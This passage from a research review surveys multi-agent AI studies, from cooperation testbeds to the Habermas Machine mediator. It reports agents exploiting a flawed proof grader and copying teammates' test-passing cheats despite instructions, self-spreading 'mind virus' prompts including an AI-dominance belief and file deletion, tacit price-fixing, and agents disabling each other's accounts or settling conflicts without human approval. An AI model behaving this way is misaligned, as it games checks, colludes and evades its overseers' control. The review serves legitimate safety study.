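| fluffy_fluffyagent | 2 | 2 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 3 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 4 |
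| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 5 |
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 6 |

The agent that ranked first when playing with the organisers' characters ranked last when playing with the other finalists, below a baseline that had previously ranked sixteenth. Elo ratings are noisy when agents are close together, but three other ranking methods gave the same top three in the final. An agent can evidently cooperate well with one set of strangers and badly with another, so a single score for "cooperative ability" may be misleading.

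Smith and colleagues also had a language model read the agents' logs. The agents commonly got distracted, made selfish decisions or lost track of their goals. A language model seems to be an imperfect judge, though. In one haggling scene, a seller called Maeve says she paid two coins for each apple, then offers to sell them at a loss, for one and a half each. The model's summary described her negotiating style favorably, as a balance of assertiveness and flexibility.

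Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the new ones. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents may have overfitted, meaning that the teams had adapted them to details of the scenarios they could see. If so, the low scores partly reflect how teams prepared for this contest rather than what language models can do. Gemma 2 also sometimes failed to write anything relevant. It was small even for 2024, so the 0.426 is a poor guide to how agents built on the best models of 2026 would do. Running the same scenarios on newer models would separate the model's limits from those of the code around it.

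### Does better cooperation help agents collude?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which Leibo co-wrote, sets out the purpose of this research. It proposes making cooperation a field of AI research in its own right, which would build agents that can cooperate and tools that help people and machines find outcomes that benefit them all.

However, "all of them" may not include everyone affected, as when sellers collude to keep prices high. To collude, agents need to predict each other, keep promises and punish cheats, which are the same skills they need for the cooperation we want. A testbed that helps researchers build agents with these skills may also help them build better colluders.

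This objection still applies to Melting Pot's main score, because the score counts only the rewards of the agents under test. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, six of these focal agents meet two strangers that always cooperate. The focal agents score highest by cooperating with each other and exploiting the strangers. Concordia's strike scenario has a related problem, because the workers do well if they stick together against the boss, and whether that is cooperation or collusion depends on whether you take the workers' side or the boss's.

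In 2021, Leibo and colleagues offered a partial reply, which was to use the same test to measure how much the strangers earn and how equally they share it. The researchers suggest that these measures may indicate how agents would affect people. On average, strangers earned more when they played with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, even though the prosocial agents generally got lower main scores. The exceptions were mostly games in which the prosocial agents had not learned to do their part.

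I expect most developers to aim for the main score, so this reply works only if the people who run the tests also report the secondary measures and give them some weight.

 A direct test for collusion would need scenarios in which the agents gain by working together and lose points for doing so.

### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Researchers also use these testbeds to learn about people, though the simulated people may not behave like real ones. A language model's training data includes a great deal about strikes and village councils, but the model may reproduce what people usually say about such situations rather than what they would do. In Concordia, a language model can play every character and also the game master, which decides what happens to them. If the model is wrong about how people bargain, the characters will act on that error and the game master will treat the result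 as plausible.

Vezhnevets and colleagues did not claim to have solved this. They expected the method, like any other, to have weaknesses, and hoped to learn when it works. They thought it most promising for situations that involve communication, common sense and shared meanings, which are hard to put into equations. This is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't show that the results are right.

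Results from the older apple games can at least be compared with human behaviour. In experiments that Perolat and colleagues cite, people played a similar game for money and often solved the problem by dividing the resource into territories. When Perolat and colleagues gave only one of twelve agents the beam, that agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably. The resemblance is encouraging but limited, because the people agreed on a division and the agent imposed one by force. They present their model as a simplification that emphasises learning by trial and error, and don't claim that it is more realistic than standard game theory.

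How much the objection matters depends on what the simulation is used for. The contest tested software agents, so its results can be informative about those agents even if no real merchant would behave like the ones in the haggling scenario. The objection is much more serious if someone wants to predict how a real community will respond to a policy. Researchers would then need to compare the simulation with what real people did, preferably in an experiment too recent to be in the language model's training data.

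### Who uses the testbeds now?

Other researchers still use Melting Pot, but often for its games and not for the test with strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of agents that communicate, used four of the games and left out the test scenarios because it studied cooperation between agents that had trained together. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) used three games to check whether a method for giving game characters distinct personalities also works outside the game it was designed for. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) was closer to Melting Pot's original purpose and used six games to study how agents adapt to different teammates and opponents. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) used four games.

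The 2026 study ran version 2.4.0, which shows that the software still works but not that Google DeepMind is still developing it. Researchers who want sequential social dilemmas have newer options, such as the test suite *SocialJax* (2025).

Concordia shows clearer signs of recent activity. ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, recorded a change to the code in late August 2025, when about 1,000 people had bookmarked the project and 211 copies had been made for separate development. The *concordia* page on AgentIndex, a directory of AI tools, dates the latest update to May 6, 2026 and lists about 1,400 bookmarks. Bookmarks measure interest more than use, but the update suggests that somebody was still maintaining the code in 2026.

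Concordia is also used outside the AI companies. The United Nations University built a web application for making Concordia simulations without programming, since even a simple scenario with four agents otherwise takes about 350 lines of code. The university hopes the simulations will help explain why communities adopt or reject sustainable practices. This kind of use most needs a comparison with real people. According to the university's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026), anyone can now use and modify the application's code.

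## What happens when many language-model agents interact?

Melting Pot and Concordia put agents into games designed to require cooperation. Researchers have also given groups of language-model agents more ordinary work, such as proving theorems, writing code, running a shop or selling a used bicycle. Agents that behave well alone often behave worse in these groups, by copying each other's cheating, fixing prices or sabotaging each other's work. The results vary greatly between models, though, and small changes to the setup can remove some of the problems.

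### One hundred agents and a flawed grader

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), six researchers at Google DeepMind, wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate on mathematics. Their paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, is mostly about cheating and whistleblowing among the agents, which they hadn't planned to study. Two of the six, Leibo and Vezhnevets, had earlier worked on Melting Pot and Concordia.

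According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 conjectures, ranging from simple exercises to open problems. The conjectures were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, which received a copy of every proof the grader accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and give no credit for it, but the only enforcement came from the grader, which had a flaw.

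In just under an hour, the group solved 37 of the problems honestly. Then an agent called prover-theta found the flaw and got a false proof accepted. The proof went into the library, where other agents studied it and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Anthropic's Jack Clark, in *Import AI 472*, an issue of his newsletter, lists the four groups into which the researchers sorted the agents:

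| Group | Share | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite their instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Fourteen of the 100 agents cheated. That overall rate understates how tempting the flaw was, because only 38 agents knew about it. Of those 38, 37% cheated.

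The converts' written reasoning suggests why they started cheating. An accepted proof closed the problem to everyone else, so an honest agent could work hard on a proof and still lose the problem to another agent's false proof, which took almost no effort. The converts could also see false proofs entering the library without penalty, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff.

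The whistleblowers messaged their peers, posted public warnings and filed bug reports, some with proposed fixes. One wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving things until the organisers restored the integrity of the contest. None of this stopped the cheating. The bug reports went to an address that nobody read until the run was over. The agents also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it.

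Paglieri and colleagues don't think a better grader would be enough, because agents that look for flaws are faster and more persistent than the people who fix them. They draw on Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities govern shared resources. They see the library as such a resource and think it needs rules, a way to settle disputes, and penalties that start small and increase. They also argue against stopping the agents from communicating, because the whistleblowers discovered the cheat through the same library that spread it.

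A case study like this can show that a behaviour is possible and in what order events happened, but not which part of the setup caused it. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was not a one-off. Within half an hour, the agents saw a method that worked, saw the grader accept it and lost problems to others using it. Any one of these might have been enough to make them cheat, and the only way to find out is to vary them one at a time.

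### What makes cheating spread?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments at Harvard Business School. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test had the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Writing code to pass the faulty test anyway counted as cheating. In the team versions, agents could also open a file that showed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it.

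When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat and changed only the file's notes about it. When the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, and 34% of them cheated. Approval evidently has a large effect on copying, but many agents will copy a method that works even when they can see that it was caught.

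These results help explain why DeepMind's whistleblowers failed. When an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the file showed the cheat without a label, compared with 82% if the file marked it as accepted. DeepMind's library contained only accepted proofs, so the system had already approved any false proof a whistleblower could find there.

Some agents cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, before they could see any teammates' code, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents working without it. A company could easily include such a sentence without expecting it to have any effect.

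Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The effect of a single accepted cheat differed in other models. Cheating rose from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models. Vaid tested only one, and cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

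OpenAI has a multi-agent team that contributed to its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). Vaid's experiments are about what can go wrong with agents rather than what they can achieve.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any labels. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the following three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the overall share reached only 12%. The cheating did not carry over to the next problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It lasted longer in a different experiment, in which agents went on to a new problem within the same conversation. There, 70% of those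 who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not.

The 94% figure comes from a situation where cheating was unusually tempting, because no honest code could pass every test. DeepMind's agents, by contrast, had already solved 37 problems honestly before the cheating began. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about what causes cheating than about how often agents will cheat in practice. With the same model and the same rule against cheating, what an agent saw of its teammates' work explained most of the difference in cheating rates. A company that tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and might have thought the problem was small.

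### Can an idea spread by itself?

Copying a cheat helps an agent pass its tests, but Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied whether an idea can spread when it has nothing to do with the task. All four authors work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads an agent to pass it on to other agents. To make one, they had a language model write many versions of a text, tested how well each spread, and had the model write new versions based on the results.

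The first test used a team of six coding agents, one of which had instructions to spread a belief by messaging the others. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if, by the end, the notes in its memory file clearly advocated the belief. A love of whales spread among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers.

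The belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In one run, Gemini agents abandoned their coding task and wrote manifestos into shared files. Agents that held the belief often discussed converting or "purging" the others, but they rarely took any action that would have done real harm.

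A second test was a simplified model of a large network. Two agents meet, exchange messages and then forget the conversation, so an idea survives only if the agent has written it into its files. Each newly infected agent meets another agent that has never encountered the idea. If the chance of infection at each meeting is *p*, the idea keeps spreading when infected agents meet more than 1/*p* others on average. At 50%, for example, they must meet more than two on average.

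Many ideas changed as they spread. A claim about American dominance became a remark about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. Instructions to perform an action lasted better, especially when they told each agent to copy the text word for word. Some of these actions were harmful, such as deleting a user's files. GPT-5.4, which had rejected the idea of AI dominance in the coding team, was about as susceptible to these instructions as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them completely.

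A paragraph in an agent's standing instructions warning it about self-spreading ideas gave almost total protection, even against viruses the researchers had developed to overcome it. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the virus. Agents with a task were also harder to infect than idle ones, mainly because they got distracted and didn't pass the message on.

This warning worked, although DeepMind's rule against cheating did not. One possible reason is that the warning described what the agent was about to encounter, so the agent could recognise it. The rule relied on a threat, and the agents could see that nobody was carrying it out.

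Papadopoulos and colleagues call mind viruses a real but currently limited risk. In a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, viruses that relied on persuasion alone failed to spread. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to spread viruses but no very successful ones. They developed most of their viruses against two small models that were relatively easy to infect, so the tests are weaker evidence of what a skilled attacker could do to a stronger model.

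### What happens when the agents are copies?

In most of these experiments, the agents were copies of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests by the company's Frontier Red Team in which copies of Claude often made the same choice where people would have made different ones. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared program the same name.

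A shared habit can cause harm when agents compete for a limited resource. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with a fixed capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but with all of them doing it, almost nothing got through.

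Copies can also collude easily. The team set up markets with three to eight sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they matched each other's publicly listed prices to the penny, leaving no messages between them for an investigator to find. The software at German petrol stations may have reached a similar result by learning from past sales, but these agents needed only a few rounds.

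A manager agent may also be a poor check on a copy of itself. Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs first had Claude run a small shop out of a refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shopkeeper agent, Claudius, lost money and let employees talk it into bad deals. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius got a manager called Seymour Cash, which was also Claude.

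Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree, although a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Some nights, they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic attributed many of Cash's failings to blind spots it shared with Claudius. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, probably because it had a separate job.

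The shop's finances did improve in the second phase, but Anthropic had also upgraded the model, added better tools and made Claudius check costs and delivery times before answering customers. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much each change contributed, and Anthropic suggests that the shop may have made money despite its manager.

### Conflict and trust

Agents can also clash when their instructions conflict. The Frontier Red Team gave three copies of the same model access to one computer and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work.

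The outcome depended heavily on the model. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, 98% ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. But in some runs, the stronger models locked the others out before making peace.

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the conflict with a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The losing agents gave up and let the winner take over. This is better than fighting, but it meant that two of the three agents did not follow their instructions, under an agreement that no person had approved. Anthropic would like agents to stop and ask a human in such cases, and in many of the successful runs they did.

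Agents in a group also have to decide whom to believe. In one test, an agent had to choose the best route based on reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. In another test, four agents had to make a decision such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the right answer depended on facts that only one agent had. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

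An agent that became more suspicious of everyone would probably do better in the first test and worse in the second. Anthropic points out that people rely on institutions to handle this problem. For example, a court can protect a lone witness, and a seller with a bad reputation loses customers, but agents that meet once and remember nothing can't develop reputations.

### When agents trade for people

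Anthropic has also studied agents that bargain on behalf of real people. In its *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents traded without asking the employees for approval, and one bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

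The researchers ran the market four times, and in two of the runs they randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. In one case, the stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65 and the weaker one sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

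People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice that they were getting worse deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for the stronger model's deals and 4.06 for the weaker one's. The participants were colleagues trading small items, so the price gap could be larger or smaller in a real market. The ratings are more worrying than the price gap, because people who don't know they are getting worse deals have no reason to complain or switch agents.

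Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed this with a more controlled experiment, in which employees in six offices swapped books. Each person had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking matched its owner's on 61% of pairs of books. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but random guessing would give 50%. The market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about their owners, and much less because they traded badly. The researchers then reran the markets dozens of times and again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

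### Google DeepMind's predictions about agent societies

Researchers at Google DeepMind have also written papers about what large populations of agents might do. These papers are mainly conceptual, but some of their claims can be compared with the experiments. Nenad Tomašev, who worked on the study of the 100 mathematical agents, is an author of all three papers discussed here.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents that trade with each other will form a new layer of the economy, which may move too fast for people to supervise. The authors expect that, by default, this layer will emerge unplanned and be closely connected to the human economy, so a crash among agents could cost people money. They would prefer deliberately designed markets that are partly separated from the rest of the economy.

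That separation may be hard to maintain. Clark reports that in 2026, OpenAI's agents found ways to communicate that nobody had intended.

One idea in the paper is to give each user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency, so that richer users can't outbid the rest. Project Deal, which did not test this proposal, gave every agent $100, and people with weaker agents still got worse deals. So equal budgets alone would probably not make such a market fair.

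*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the possibility that AGI will first appear as a network of agents with different skills, none of them an AGI by itself. Like Hammond and colleagues, the authors conclude that aligning each agent would not be enough, and they add that the network would need its own rules, records and oversight. Bratton and colleagues make a similar prediction in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*. They argue that major transitions in the history of life, such as the appearance of multicellular organisms, were highly social, and they expect the next leap in intelligence to be social too.

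The evidence so far is mixed on whether a group of agents can do more than its members could separately. The Frontier Red Team asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and share what they learned. Using the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. However, the group processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere, whereas each independent agent had to stay in an assigned part of the code. In the parts that both searched, the group and the independent agents found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of text processed. The group's agents built their own tools and specialised, and only 12 flaws were found by both, so working together may have helped them find flaws the independent agents missed.

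The results were worse when the agents depended on each other's work. In one test, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and every game was bad. Agents running on older models made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Most newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes into the final program. Giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference.

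There is less evidence about the rules a network would need. DeepMind's whistleblowers had no power to punish anyone, so that run can't show whether penalties would have worked. Vaid's audit note is a small test of a penalty, and 68% of agents still copied a cheat after reading that its author had been penalised. A fuller test would let agents challenge each other's work and remove false results before others could copy them.

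*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) describes content designed to manipulate the agents that read it, such as a web page with hidden instructions. Some traps would target many agents at once and exploit how they react to each other. *Mind Viruses* tested one version of this danger, text that infected agents pass on to other agents. It confirmed that such text can get some models to take harmful actions, but also that a short warning can stop it. The experiments did not test whether a trap could crash a real market, where the agents would come from several companies and have money to lose.

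## Can AI systems help groups of people find agreement?

Google DeepMind has also studied AI systems that mediate between people. The best known, the Habermas Machine, takes people's written opinions on a political question and drafts a statement they might all accept. In British tests, participants somewhat preferred its statements to those of amateur human mediators, and groups ended up a little less divided. Critics doubt that this counts as deliberation, because the participants never talk to each other. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought public agreement on how their own models should behave.

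### How the Habermas Machine works

The machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how free and open argument can lead to agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe the procedure in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write a short paragraph in private, usually giving an opinion and a reason for it.

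A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements on behalf of the group. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. The system then combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner, as if the five people had held an election. It does this several times, and the participants rank the winning statements themselves.

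Each participant then writes a criticism of the top-ranked statement. The models use the criticisms and the original opinions to produce revised statements in the same way. The participants rank these, then choose between the old winner and the new one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

Suppose there are only three candidate statements on the voting age. Statement A would lower it for all elections, B would lower it for local elections first, and C would keep it at 18. The model predicts these rankings:

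| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | A | B | C |
| Cat and Dan | C | B | A |
| Eve | B | A | C |

If only first choices counted, A and C would tie and B would come last. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. B beats A by three votes to two, because Cat, Dan and Eve prefer it. B also beats C by three to two, because Ann, Ben and Eve prefer it, so B wins. In other cases, no statement beats all the others. For example, A might beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The Schulze method then gives more weight to the larger victories.

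The Schulze method also keeps similar statements from splitting the vote and letting a less popular one win, as similar candidates can in an ordinary election. This is useful because a language model is likely to produce near-copies when it writes 16 statements on one question.

An earlier version, which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, combined predicted scores instead of rankings. If *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s predicted agreement with a statement and *n* is the number of people, the statement's value to the group is

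W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how strongly the system penalizes inequality. At α = 0, W is the average score. As α grows, W approaches the score of the least satisfied person. For example, a statement with scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 has a higher average than one that everyone scores 5, but a much lower minimum. The choice of α matters in theory, but Bakker and colleagues tried different values and found no reliable difference in how people rated the statements.

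Unlike rankings, averages depend on one person's 7 meaning the same as another's, and they might let people gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike something.

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the model was writing pleasant statements that anyone would accept. They left some participants' opinions out of the model's input without telling those participants. The participants who were left out agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. So the statements reflected the opinions of the particular group.

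### Better than a human mediator?

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements the group preferred. Participants saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no round of criticism, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

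That is a modest advantage over people with little experience, and it doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional mediator. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants agreed with them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. The researchers put more weight on speed, since the machine took seconds and the human mediators took minutes.

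Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, but they thought the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion. That may be what the researchers meant when they listed "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages in their summary.

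The round of criticism seems to help. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. People may like a statement more after working on it, so the researchers ran another test in which some of the revised statements ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked these below the revised statements that used the criticisms.

### Did the groups become less divided?

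Participants rated their position on each question before and after the discussions. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60. Across the three sets of groups, which included 1,692 people, the score rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, the score rises by 40 points when one person joins the majority, so the average effect was equivalent to one person doing so in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 23% to 39%, so most were still divided at the end.

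To test whether seeing each other's opinions was enough to increase agreement, the researchers had 372 more people rate each other's opinions without any group statement. Agreement in these groups did not change.

But these people only read and rated what others had written and couldn't reply, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine works better than a conversation. It also doesn't show that the mediator has to be an AI system, because opinions converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The researchers had not planned this last analysis in advance.

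The machine's effect on minorities was mixed. In groups that disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. But minorities influenced the machine's statements at least in proportion to their size. The researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree", then estimated how much each side had influenced the statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and had 29% of the influence on the first statements and 36% on the revised ones. Their influence probably rose because they used their criticisms to object. This measures which side a statement favours, but not whether it includes the minority's reasons.

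### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online platform for paid tasks. For a more realistic test, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who were representative of the UK population. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. On five of them, opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups:

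| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two than for the others. Views on Brexit did not change. The share of people opposing free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

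If separate groups all move the same way after using the same AI system, the system may be steering them. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. This is reassuring, but a sample of 200 people could miss a small effect, and a comparison between groups might not detect a slant present in all the statements. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so there was no similar group without it for comparison. Changing people's opinions is close to persuasion, which the companies test for separately.

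The participants also received no factual information about the questions, although a citizens' assembly usually hears from experts before its discussions. *Democratic AI Is Possible* (2024), which proposes a framework for judging how democratic AI projects are, assesses the Habermas Machine and lists this lack of information as a limitation. If everyone in a group believes the same false claim about asylum seekers, the machine may write it into the group's statement, and everyone may endorse it.

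Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this and say that anyone using the machine for real decisions should make it part of a larger process. A follow-up by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggests that an AI assistant could give participants balanced information before they write their opinions. It also warns that such an assistant could lead people to predetermined conclusions. The proposal would fix the lack of information, but it would give whoever chose the information a lot of influence over the result.

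### Is it deliberation?

The political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández makes the most detailed criticism in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025). He sees deliberation as a public exchange of reasons, in which people defend their positions and may change them in response to what others say. Users of the Habermas Machine write alone and rank statements alone. He argues that when their views change, they are responding to an algorithm's prediction of what they will accept rather than to each other's arguments.

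Palomo Hernández also thinks the designers misread Habermas when they cite him for the idea that rational people will agree under ideal conditions. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas wanted people to enter a discussion open to agreement, but did not think they had to reach it. A good discussion can end with both sides understanding exactly why they disagree. He argues that this outcome would have to count as a failure for a machine whose purpose is to produce agreement.

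This second objection is only partly right. A group statement can record that members agree on one point and disagree on another, and participants may endorse it as a fair record of the discussion. But the system selects statements by predicted approval, so a blunt statement that the group's differences are irreconcilable will be selected only if its predicted approval is higher than that of the alternatives.

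The first objection is stronger, and the designers largely accept it. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), an account of a public talk, Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" and agreed that it loses emotional cues and the bonds people form in person. He suggested combining it with ordinary discussion. The 2026 paper adds, in favour of privacy, that people may be more honest when nobody can judge them. In surveys after the experiments, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view.

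Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, points out in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other more. This matters if they later have to live with a decision together. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say it is an open question whether people need such bonds to accept a policy and carry it out. They also argue that a discussion in a room leaves out nearly everyone the decision affects, while an AI system might include thousands.

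An experiment could settle part of this dispute by having some groups use the machine and others talk face to face with a trained facilitator. Researchers would then compare the groups' statements, what the participants thought of each other, and whether they still supported the outcome a few months later.

Sætra also worries that people may trust a statement because they think a machine is neutral. Participants in the 2024 experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. This could have raised their approval, for the reason Sætra gives, or lowered it, since some people distrust algorithms even when they perform well. Researchers could test which effect occurs by showing people the same statement with different labels for who wrote it.

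### Has anyone used it?

Palomo Hernández wrote in October 2025 that Google DeepMind had not made the machine available to the public and that only its designers had tested it. The company has published the data, so others can check the analysis. In January 2026, the designers still listed basic questions about real use as open, such as whether people would take part in good faith when the result mattered. Someone who understood the system could misstate an opinion to pull the group statement in one direction, and the designers don't yet know how well this would work. The closest thing to a practical application they mention is a similar tool for writing the fact-checking notes that users add to posts on X. Early results from that tool are promising.

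The designers hope to include far more people, but they have only tested groups of up to five. For 1,000 people, they propose 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. Participants could check each stage, whereas a single summary of 1,000 opinions would be hard to check. Nobody knows yet whether a final statement that 1,000 people can accept would have any substance or be very bland.

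Participants' time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator saves work for the organisers, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would allow much larger discussions, but it would strengthen Palomo Hernández's main objection, since people would no longer even read each other's positions.

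### A rule that people voted for

Google DeepMind tried a different approach, called Democratic AI, two years before the successor to the Bakker paper appeared. An AI system designed a rule for sharing money instead of writing statements, and people voted on the rule after trying it for a while. Matt Botvinick, now at the Anthropic Institute, was an author of this study and of both early papers on the mediator.

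In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four play an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, which were often smaller. The players chose how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them.
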